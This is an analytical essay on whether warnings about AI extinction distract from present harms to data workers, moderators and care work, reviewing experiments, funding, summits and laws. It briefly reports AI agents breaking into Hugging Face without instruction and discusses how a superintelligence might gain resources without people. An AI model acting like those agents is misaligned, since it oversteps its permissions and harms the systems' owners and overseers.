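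The most common objection to the calculation is that nobody knows the probability. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, says in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that such forecasts are "better understood as prophecies", because they all include crucial assumptions that nobody can test. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk completely unquantifiable and complains that a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. Hinton's own figures support the complaint, because they differ by more than 3 billion expected deaths. Bensinger and colleagues quote him saying that he would tell governments 10 per cent over twenty years, but also, in April 2024, that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 per cent.

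Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, suggests examining what goes into a single percentage by treating risk as the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a capable system turns against people in the next ten years, and a 5 per cent chance that it could then kill everyone. The combined chance is 1 per cent, or 80 million expected deaths. If the second figure is 0.05 per cent instead, expected deaths fall to 800,000. Two people could therefore agree about how likely AI is to go wrong and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

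The forecasters seem to know least about the second number. Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND studied three ways AI might kill everyone, using nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule out extinction, but found that all three would need human action and that anyone attempting them would face significant constraints. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* complains that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. A scientist who builds language models may have a good idea of how often they disobey instructions but no special knowledge of how a virus spreads. Even so, Talking Points Memo advises critics on the left not to dismiss the warnings reflexively.

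### Price's low bar

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price objects that the journal could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with the certainty required, though he does not claim that extinction is likely.

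Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's boosters, warned that cold weather might make the seals fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died in the launch. NASA's managers had said they were aiming for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the actual risk at about one in 100. Price thinks a technology that might threaten the whole species ought to be far safer than either figure. He suggests the record of commercial airlines, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even at that level, the expected loss from a danger to 8 billion people would be 800 deaths.

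Price considers two objections. The first is that the shuttle engineers had real evidence for their probabilities. He replies that they had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers always have to use experts' rough and disputed estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. In the second objection, known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless you give him your wallet. However little you believe him, he can keep raising the number until the expected loss outweighs the wallet. If tiny probabilities count, it seems that anyone with a horrible enough story can veto anything. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable in general, but says it does not apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities are very far from tiny.

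This second reply is weaker than it looks because it relies on the probabilities that Vermeer and others doubt. If Hinton's 10 per cent is a guess, it can't prove that the real figure isn't one in a billion. Price has better support in the number of leading scientists who are worried, and he says we shouldn't doubt their expertise just because their news is unwelcome. But he admits that the comparison with *Challenger* is imperfect here, because the Thiokol engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted.

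The writer Cal Newport thinks the burden of proof lies with the people who warn about AI risk. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he says he will start worrying about paddocks for a Tyrannosaurus when somebody convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs, and that "in the meantime, we have real problems to tackle". Price would say that Newport has the burden the wrong way round, because wrongly ignoring a threat to everyone does much more harm than wrongly investigating one. An emergency room examines many people with indigestion to avoid missing a heart attack. Newport also supported his view by saying that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations, which is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face.

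Price's principle sets a low bar for investigating a danger, but it does not settle how much money the danger should get or whether it should come before anything else, as some defenders need it to. An emergency room, for example, examines everyone with chest pain but does not operate on all of them. Price says that resources are limited and asks why people should not care about both short-term and long-term risks.

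### Certain harms in the same calculation

Critics have a further objection that would hold even if everyone agreed on the probability. Almost any certain harm looks small beside 80 million expected deaths, and reducing the probability hardly helps, since one chance in 10,000 still gives 800,000. The total counts only deaths, so it would leave out the post-traumatic stress that Kenyan moderators describe. The calculation can therefore seem to justify ignoring any present harm, as long as somebody puts the chance of extinction at one in a few thousand.

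Part of the answer is that the calculation measures how bad a danger is, not how much good the next dollar would do. If a foundation spent $10 million on safety research and cut the probability of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation. If the same money cut the probability by only one in a billion, it would save eight, and the foundation might do more good by paying for the moderators' treatment. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The 80 million figure is therefore a good reason to look for ways of reducing the risk, but it does not show that any particular grant should go to safety research rather than to workers.

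The calculation also leaves out who caused the harm. A defender can accept that a company owes treatment to moderators who became ill doing its work. The size of a possible catastrophe is relevant to how governments and donors should use discretionary money, but it does not remove the company's obligation.

### The distraction claim, premise by premise

Many defenders would rather not compare harms at all, and argue that nobody has shown that talk of extinction takes anything away from workers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, make this case in the most detail. They collected versions of the distraction claim from journalism and blogs and rebuilt it as a formal argument. (One of the seven, Risto Uuk, is at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Pause letter, so they are not disinterested.)

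In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction of the argument, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves, helps companies frame the discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would be a distraction.

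Investment has grown. Defenders cite a figure of $25.2 billion for generative AI funding, nearly eight times the 2022 level, but find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money and that the rapid progress then made people afraid. They add that more investment need not harm work on present problems, since it could fund that work too. Events since then have mostly supported them on whether the warnings are hype. Big Technology points out that the warnings of September 2026 led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed growth to justify their valuations, and concludes that if this was marketing it was "a massive failure". According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic's leaked prospectus does warn investors of "existential risks to humanity". But companies routinely list risks in prospectuses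 so that investors cannot later claim they were not told, and this warning may well be there for the same reason.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent in the debate, but note that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement. They think executives owe their influence to money and power they already had. Tobacco and energy companies, for example, have long dominated discussion of their own products, usually by playing down the risks. They concede that executives who push for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but don't think that talk of extinction makes executives do this.

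Swoboda and colleagues find only limited evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024, when Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. A few months later, whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff reporting safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues infer that OpenAI was trying to limit discussion of all harms, including future ones. They accept that a company could distract people somewhat by talking only about systems that don't exist yet and openly belittling present harms, but they consider this risky because frightened voters tend to want more regulation.

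Swoboda and colleagues argue that politicians have not followed the pattern either. The governor of California, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. On the second premise, they argue that attention is not always fixed. They accept that there could be some trade-offs, for example if a laboratory had to choose between removing bias from its training data and a measure that would do more against existential risk. They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", which does not mean that it is false.

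The paper is a useful check on writers who treat distraction as obvious. In September 2026 the Los Angeles Times still asserted, without any measurement, that warnings of extinction distract from job losses and environmental damage. But critics of the risk debate also have good replies. Their case does not need all four effects to be real, since any one could draw attention away from workers. And the evidence against each effect is mostly anecdotal. Google's apology for embarrassing pictures shows that it cares about its brand, but is weak evidence of how it lobbies. Newsom vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill, but California's legislators had already spent time on it that they could have spent on something else.

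The premise about executives has also become more plausible since 2025. If Khan describes Amodei's proposal correctly, Amodei used the danger of his own products to argue that companies should police themselves and that the government should relax antitrust law. This connects talk of extinction fairly directly to a request for self-regulation. It is still unclear whether the request left data workers worse off.

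### Why people rarely object to other causes

Some defenders answer the distraction claim by noting that people rarely make the same complaint about other subjects. A doctor who campaigns against hospital infections does not usually hear that she is distracting the public from waiting lists. If anything, an editor whose readers are newly interested in hospitals will print more about waiting lists and less about football. The two AI causes ought to work the same way, since both concern the same companies and often the same software.

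These defenders suspect that the complaint is partly about group standing. If a minister takes extinction seriously, Yudkowsky and others who have warned about it for years will look prescient, while Gebru and others who dismissed it will look mistaken. Reporters may then trust the first group more on every question about AI, including those that Gebru has studied and they have not. People tend to call something a distraction when its supporters are their opponents. A campaigner for better buses may say it about a new motorway because the people who want the motorway usually vote against the buses. Some defenders also conclude that their own side should never argue for working on extinction instead of present harms.

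This argument about motives explains the bitterness of the dispute quite well, but it does little to refute the critics. People can call a danger a distraction because they think it doesn't exist, without being jealous of those who warn about it. That is roughly how Gebru and Bender see superintelligence, so they reject the comparison with hospital infections, which are real. This part of the dispute depends on whether the danger is real, and an argument about motives cannot establish that.

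A group's standing also has practical effects. Prospect argues that the real case against the warnings concerns how the AI industry has framed the debate, and that the probabilities are secondary. If the witnesses at a Senate hearing come overwhelmingly from the technology industry, a content moderator in Nairobi has little chance of getting her wages on the agenda, so she may reasonably care about her group's standing.

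A more optimistic version of the reply is that worries about AI usually strengthen one another. Someone who learns a new reason to fear a product rarely becomes more relaxed about the old ones, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are consistent with this. Newport, for example, doubts that superintelligence is near, but in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he uses the companies' own talk of extinction as a reason to act against them. He calls Marcus's proposed boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products a good start and suggests that Congress might be next.

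Even people who make this reply allow for exceptions. A foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which problems to fund, and politicians who hear five arguments for a law may attack the weakest and ignore the other four. Worries may also strengthen one another while their remedies do not. Newport wants to protect the public from dangerous agents. A boycott of chatbots might put pressure on their makers, but it would not raise a rater's hourly pay and could put her out of work.

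### Weapons and swarms of agents

In 2026 some defenders began to argue that events had made the division between present harms and speculative dangers obsolete. The journalist Kelsey Piper and the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner replied to Gebru that critics now count autonomous weapons and swarms of agents among the "present harms". If Piper and Turner are right, the critics now share some of the fears they used to dismiss.

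Turner's career is evidence that a person can care about both present and future dangers. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he recalls that his campaign inside Google began in January, after officers of the US Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people. He objected to Google selling cloud services to the parts of the department involved. He then tried to prevent a military contract without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who never replied to Turner. Google signed a deal with the Pentagon a few weeks later, and Turner left on 9 June without another job.

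Turner's account is less flattering to other people who warn about AI. Hinton and Bengio had signed a call for red lines that named lethal autonomous weapons as an example, but Turner writes that they stayed publicly silent when defending those lines meant opposing the American government. He also says that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Price cites as a leading voice on AI risk, agreed on stage to push his own organisation for a public statement, which never appeared. Turner concludes that society cannot rely on principled individuals and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. Labour critics had reached a similar conclusion about companies' voluntary promises to contractors' staff.

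The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* has a strong answer to the claim that events have vindicated the risk debate. It argues that killer robots already exist and kill because they follow human orders. Its example is Lavender, an AI tool that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Abraham reported that other automated systems tracked the targets so that the army could bomb them at home, usually at night and with their families. The article argues that speculation about out-of-control machines helps people avoid thinking about fully obedient ones.

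The two sides do differ here. Much technical work on AI safety aims to make systems do what their developers or users want. A weapon that did so perfectly would still kill the people its owners chose, and better alignment might make it more useful to them. But the AI risk debate also covers people who use AI to kill on a large scale, and Turner was trying to restrict what an obedient system could be ordered to do. So the reply from events works better for defenders who worry about misuse than for those who think only about loss of control.

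The swarms are harder for critics to explain as obedience, because nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times, following Vermeer, still blames the people in charge for encouraging the agents' behaviour and not watching them closely enough, and says that humans are what we should worry about. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument, that because AI endangers humanity only through human failings, we can address those failings and need few resources for scenarios in which machines take over. They reply that almost any accident can be described as a human failing if the decisions are traced back far enough, and that the claim is then uninformative. People may have to study the takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. That seems right, but it also partly supports the critics, because if careless supervision is part of the danger,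 any account of it should include the people who supervise and check these systems, along with their hours and pay.

The shift that Piper and Turner describe is only partial. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* (2026), Gebru told CNN that talk of future autonomous machines and rivalry between states left existing problems in the background. The examples given were algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and the concentration of power in a few companies. She was known for studying present harms such as discrimination long before the summer of 2026. None of the three examples is directly about labour, though she has often criticised the exploitation of data workers elsewhere.

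### Labour and care in the defenders' own accounts

Nearly all these replies address the distraction claim. Far fewer address the omission claim, that the risk debate leaves labour and care out of its account of what is at risk. A defender could say that extinction would kill carers and data workers along with everyone else, so an argument about 8 billion deaths already includes them. That argument includes them as possible victims, but it doesn't cover their work or what would happen to it in a disaster that people survived.

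Swoboda and colleagues widen the gap by proposing that "existential risk" should primarily mean extinction. They have a sensible reason, since people on both sides use the term loosely. But this narrower definition leaves out the futures that humanity survives, in which the fate of care would matter most. When they discuss the distraction claim, their examples of present harms are mainly misinformation, invasions of privacy and bias.

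Some people who fear catastrophe also talk about work. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues mention Amodei's prediction that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Noahpinion reports that Sanders, who campaigns with union leaders, is drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for anyone who works on it. The Future of Life Institute listed harm to labour among its concerns in 2023 and later signed the AFL-CIO's letter to Congress. These are fair counterexamples to the charge that defenders never think about workers, but they are mostly about people who might lose their jobs to AI. They have little to do with the people who label its data, and none is about care.

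Labour does appear in one technical dispute about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues discuss an argument by Blake Richards and others that a superintelligence would want to keep people alive because it would depend on them for its energy, computer chips and data centres. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it could probably obtain resources without human assistance, for example by making money on financial markets or swaying public opinion with deepfakes. But both examples seem to involve a good deal of human assistance. Money is useful to a machine only if people will accept it in exchange for work such as repairing power stations. A defender who wanted to show that a superintelligence could manage without people would have to account for each job involved, including looking after the engineers' children while their parents are at work.

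## Whether concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms

Both sides have relied mostly on anecdotes, such as Google's apology for its image generator, to argue about whether fear of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Better evidence comes from three experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran in 2024. They tested whether alarming news about AI's future made people worry less about the harms it causes now.

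### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology and let each person take part only once. The first study, on 1 February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

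Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in the writing would not affect the answers.

In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how serious it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

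The catastrophe headlines did change people's minds about catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. The effects of the same headlines on those ratings were as follows:

| Question about present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
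| Capability of AI to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Capability of AI to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven numbers go in the opposite direction from what the distraction claim predicts, but most could be noise. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5 per cent level, three or four would look significant even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the February increase was clearly significant. The May fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted P value of 0.051.

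That fall is the result most relevant to the critics' case, because it suggests that people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms mattered less. The June study was larger and did not reproduce it. The published P value implies that the June figure is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large loss of concern therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The results might also differ because the May sample was half British and the June sample was entirely American.

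In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally. People who only partly believe a warning may have little reason to stop worrying about other things. Someone who reads about extinction every week from sources she trusts might react differently from someone who reads five headlines once and answers questions immediately afterwards.

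The article's title says flatly that the narratives "do not distract". Hoes was more careful, and closer to the data, when she said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The article names bias, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses as present harms, but mentions neither care nor data work. The finding about job losses is somewhat useful to a debate about labour, but many participants could lose their own jobs to AI, and after a frightening headline people probably find it easier to keep worrying about themselves than about a stranger in Nairobi. Concern for moderators could also already be so low that no headline could reduce it much. Researchers could better test the labour critics' claim by asking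 directly about the pay and health of data workers, and by comparing headlines about extinction with headlines about bias, which might compete with data work for attention just as much.

### Why institutions may behave differently

A reader can worry about both catastrophe and present harms, but a parliamentary committee has to choose what to hold hearings on. As an invented example, suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI a year, with one on catastrophe, four on working conditions and five on other subjects. After its members read about extinction, their concern about catastrophe rises from 4 to 7 out of 10, while their concern for workers stays at 8. The next year they hold four hearings on catastrophe, two on working conditions and four on other subjects. An experiment measuring the members' concern would show no distraction, although the number of hearings on working conditions has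 halved.

The committee could also hold more hearings, in which case workers might lose nothing. Ratings of concern can't show which it would do. Institutions also listen to some people much more than others. A minister who meets the heads of AI companies every month may end up with different priorities from a public that worries mainly about jobs.

### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

By the end of 2023, there was some evidence about attention and money. The burst of news about extinction that spring, including the Pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk, made it possible to compare the months before and after.

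Google searches for the best-known critics and their organisations mostly held steady or rose, as did searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias". A regression used search data from January 2022 onwards and allowed for general interest in AI. It linked a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Bender and 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. For most of the 14 subjects, the effect could not be distinguished from zero.

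The regression is only valid if nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe. A television debate between Bender and somebody who feared extinction, for example, would have increased both. The 14 subjects did not include data work or care. The subject most closely related to pay was copyright, which matters to artists, and it had the largest negative effect, a fall of 0.3 standard deviations. That is poor evidence of distraction, because copyright covers far more than AI and searches for it rose over the period.

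Prominent critics also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender. Perhaps reporters covering predictions of extinction wanted someone to dispute them. If so, the predictions gave the critics a larger audience, though it may have come for the argument about extinction and taken only a brief interest in data workers.

Grants are more concrete evidence. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, which raised the annual amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take many months to arrange a grant, so some of these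 decisions may have predated the news about extinction, but the critics' funding clearly did not collapse.

Funding for work on present harms had not collapsed by October 2025, when ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme with labour and the economy as one of its five areas. Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, was not among them. This matters because one cause can take money from another only if the two compete for the same donors. Some newer donor may have funded safety research with money that would otherwise have supported data workers, but the critics have not identified one.

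Campaigns also compete for the public's time. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025) that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. They attributed this partly to people's reluctance to think about death and difficulty grasping exponential growth. If hardly anyone was protesting about extinction, those protests can't have drawn many people away from labour campaigns. The alarm of summer 2026 may have changed this.

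Environmentalism offers an imperfect comparison. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and comes from many of the same sources as climate change. Over the past decade, exposure to outdoor air pollution fell in richer countries and stayed roughly flat, at very high levels, in poorer ones. The improvement in richer countries shows that concern about a distant danger does not always prevent progress on a present one, though nobody knows how much faster the air would have improved if governments had not been concerned about climate change.

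### More stories, smaller share

The same difficulty affects news coverage. Suppose a newspaper prints 10 stories about AI catastrophe and 20 about AI and labour in one year. The next year it prints 40 about catastrophe and 30 about labour.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe stories | 10 | 40 |
| Labour stories | 20 | 30 |
| Labour's share of the two | 67 per cent | 43 per cent |

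Labour coverage grew by half, so a defender of the risk debate can argue that nothing was crowded out. A critic can point out that labour's share of the coverage fell from two-thirds to less than half. Swoboda and colleagues make the defender's point when they write that attention to immediate concerns has in some cases "even grown alongside discussions of existential risks", and a falling share would not contradict them.

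Which number matters depends on what the coverage is for. A moderator who wants more readers to know about her working conditions should care about the 30 stories. If she wants action from a minister who responds only to whatever dominates the news, she should care about the 43 per cent.

Neither number shows whether talk of extinction changed the amount of labour coverage. That depends on how many labour stories the paper would have printed in the second year without such talk. If it would have printed 22, the talk added eight stories, perhaps because editors became interested in AI generally, but if it would have printed 38, the talk displaced eight. Researchers could get closer to an answer by studying sudden events. For example, they could check whether, in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face became public, newspapers printed fewer labour stories than their earlier pattern would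 predict.

Real news coverage seems less dominated by catastrophe than the invented newspaper. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers news media in 27 countries and finds that societal risks are the most common subject, followed by legal risks, cognitive risks and unsafe content. Existential risks come fifth, ahead of only environmental risks. This is some evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's version of the distraction claim. But the ranking doesn't show how coverage has changed over time, and "societal risks" is such a broad category that coverage of them could easily omit data workers. The sample also leaves out Latin America, where Oskarina Fuentes and many other data workers live.

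### The visibility gap

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that the imbalance is more in government than in research. They describe a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers document and the speculative dangers that were the focus of the British government's AI Safety Summit and the G7's talks on AI. They argue that the focus on catastrophe "has tended to draw attention away" from pressing social problems.

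One review covered 167 papers on the risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Following citations from a core set of papers yielded 64, and searching five databases yielded 114, with 11 found both ways. The review grouped the harms into 14 categories. Bias and social prejudice appeared in 42.5 per cent of the papers, misinformation in about 27 per cent, and extreme or catastrophic risks in about 1 per cent (two papers).

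That contrasts sharply with a summit largely about catastrophe, but Domínguez Hernández and colleagues coded only the research, not the summit's agenda, the G7's documents or any government's spending. Their database search also ended in July 2023, before most researchers could have responded to that spring's warnings, so it can't show whether the warnings displaced anything.

The 1 per cent figure is probably too low for AI risk research as a whole. The database search left out books, opinion pieces and reports published outside journals and conferences, where much of the argument about extinction has taken place. It also looked for papers about foundation models, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about superintelligence long before those models existed. The choice of papers greatly affects this kind of count. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that 71 per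 cent of the papers behind the MIT Risk Repository, a database of AI risks, mention malicious actors and misuse. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues recorded misuse in a far smaller proportion of the papers they reviewed.

Other evidence does support their view that catastrophe was not researchers' main concern. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". This is compatible with the survey by Grace and colleagues, because a researcher can think extinction is a real possibility and still worry more about misinformation.

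The visibility gap supports the labour critics' case less than it first appears to. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues discuss exploited labour and unfair practices in data labelling, but none of their 14 categories is named after labour or care. The closest category, systemic social and economic harms, appeared as a harm to society in 14 per cent of the papers, about a third as many as bias did. If data workers also get little attention in the research, getting ministers to read more of it would only partly correct the omission.

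### How often one podcast discusses labour

Another way to test the omission claim is to count what people say in long conversations. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, almost every one from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman interviews AI researchers, executives and many other people, usually for two or three hours.

Koçak and colleagues had two language models independently summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation, and a third compare the summaries with the transcript. The models then extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and assigned each conclusion to one to three topics. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of argument and accepted 196 without reservation.

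This produced 1,943 conclusions. Existential risk was a topic of 209 of them, or about 11 per cent. Employment was a topic of 120, or 6 per cent, and bias of 50. Labour was therefore far from absent, but guests treated it differently from extinction:

| Topic | Conclusions | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential and extinction risk | 209 | 106 | 87 |
| Concentration of corporate and state power | 138 | 101 | 25 |
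| Employment and labour markets | 120 | 36 | 66 |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 114 | 89 | 11 |
| Bias and discrimination | 50 | 27 | 7 |

Guests drew almost three times as many pessimistic conclusions about extinction as about employment, and more than half their conclusions about labour were reassuring. But they were nearly as worried about concentrated power and misinformation as about extinction, so the podcast mainly neglected labour, not present harms in general.

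When guests did discuss work, they mostly argued about the future. Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists and looked for the disagreements that led to the others. In the debate about employment, nearly half of these were about forecasts. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would be widely shared and whether governments needed to act, and neither question concerns the people who already label data for a living.

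None of the 107 topics is named after care work or data work, though the list includes the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why nobody has found any sign of aliens) and the design of robots' gender. The models started with 30 topics from a Stanford report and could add a new one whenever none fitted, so they could have added data work if guests had said much about it. However, they might have filed a remark about raters' pay under employment.

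The counts also miss points that a guest made in support of another conclusion. One of the students noticed this with the computer scientist Andrew Ng. The student had recorded Ng's view that AI and the internet would increase inequality, which is the labour critics' subject, as a separate conclusion. The models had recorded it only as a premise for his claim that debates about aligning human-level AI are a distraction.

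This is good evidence that care and data work were marginal on one influential programme, but Fridman's guests do not represent the whole AI risk debate. A podcast for nurses or trade unionists would have produced very different numbers. The study also does not test whether concern about catastrophe displaced concern about present harms, because it combines eight years of episodes. Every episode has a date, so researchers could use the same data to check whether employment's share fell after the Pause letter.

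### Summits and government institutes

The British summit of November 2023 is the critics' best example. Three of its four discussions of risk were about dangers connected with catastrophe, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. Unions complained that they were shut out, and they had a point about both the guest list and the agenda.

The organisers had explained in advance that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or "the potential for mass automation", but thought that national governments and existing international talks could deal with these better. This is reasonable for some harms, since a British court can handle a biased decision by a British employer. It is a poor reason to leave out data work, in which an American company may hire Kenyan workers through a contractor based elsewhere. The Kenyan moderators spent years arguing about whether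 they could sue Meta in Kenya.

Later summits focused less on catastrophe. The next large one, held by the French government in Paris in February 2025, had the future of work as one of its five themes. India's summit a year later had a working group on human capital. If concern about extinction had been the main thing keeping labour off the agenda, labour should have gained when that concern receded, and to some extent it did. But just before the Indian summit, the Indian government's own think-tank was still complaining that nobody talked about informal workers. The hosts also wanted to attract investment, which may take at least as much ministerial time away from workers' complaints as concern about extinction does.

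Two governments, however, have made it official policy for their AI institutes to put severe dangers ahead of some present harms. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would study serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the American government renamed its own institute and gave it a similar concern with national security.

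Whether workers lost anything when governments set up AI safety institutes depends on what those governments would otherwise have done. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million in 2023. Ministers probably would not have spent that money on labour inspectors. A slower kind of crowding out is more plausible. An institute that hires specialists in pathogens and hacking will produce evidence on those subjects, and ministers who read its reports will tend to ask for more. After ten years the government could know a great deal about how a model might help someone make a weapon and very little about the people who rated the model's answers, even if no official decided that workers were unimportant.

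### Laws on catastrophe and laws on work

Governments have sometimes addressed both catastrophic risks and present harms. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for the most powerful general-purpose models and also treats software for hiring and managing workers as high-risk. President Biden's executive order covered both too. Donald Trump, whose administration wanted less regulation of any kind, revoked the order on his first day back in office, ending its protections in both areas.

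California is a harder case for defenders. In 2024 Governor Newsom rejected the catastrophic-risk bill but approved several on deepfakes. In autumn 2025 he signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which the state's union federation had sponsored and which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Someone looking only at 2025 could conclude that catastrophic risk took priority over present harms, at least for labour, but would conclude the opposite from 2024 alone.

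Newsom could have signed both bills, so the timing does not show that he vetoed the workers' bill because he signed the law on catastrophe. He objected that the workers' bill imposed notice requirements even on businesses using harmless tools, and employers had lobbied against it. The critics' case would be stronger if they showed that he or his staff had traded one bill against the other, or that legislators had dropped protections for workers to make room for the law on catastrophe.

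The new international convention on platform work, which came three years after the extinction statement, is the clearest gain for data workers so far. Delegates adopted it at the International Labour Organization, which deals only with labour and where unions and employers vote alongside governments. That may be why talk of extinction did so little to delay it. Data workers have no comparable representation at AI summits or security institutes, where the choice of agenda can do them more harm.

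## How far AI's present effects fall on women's jobs and on care

Leaving labour and care out of the debate matters more if AI is already doing a lot of harm in those areas. As evidence that it is, critics usually cite occupational exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or assist with. Women's jobs tend to score higher than men's. But these scores measure only what AI could do, so a woman in a highly exposed job may never lose it.

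### How exposure is calculated

Many American studies use scores from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. The paper used a government database of each occupation's tasks to estimate the share for which a language model of GPT-4's generation could double a worker's productivity. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) uses a version of the scores that counts a task in full if the model alone would be enough, and as half if someone would first have to build extra software around it.

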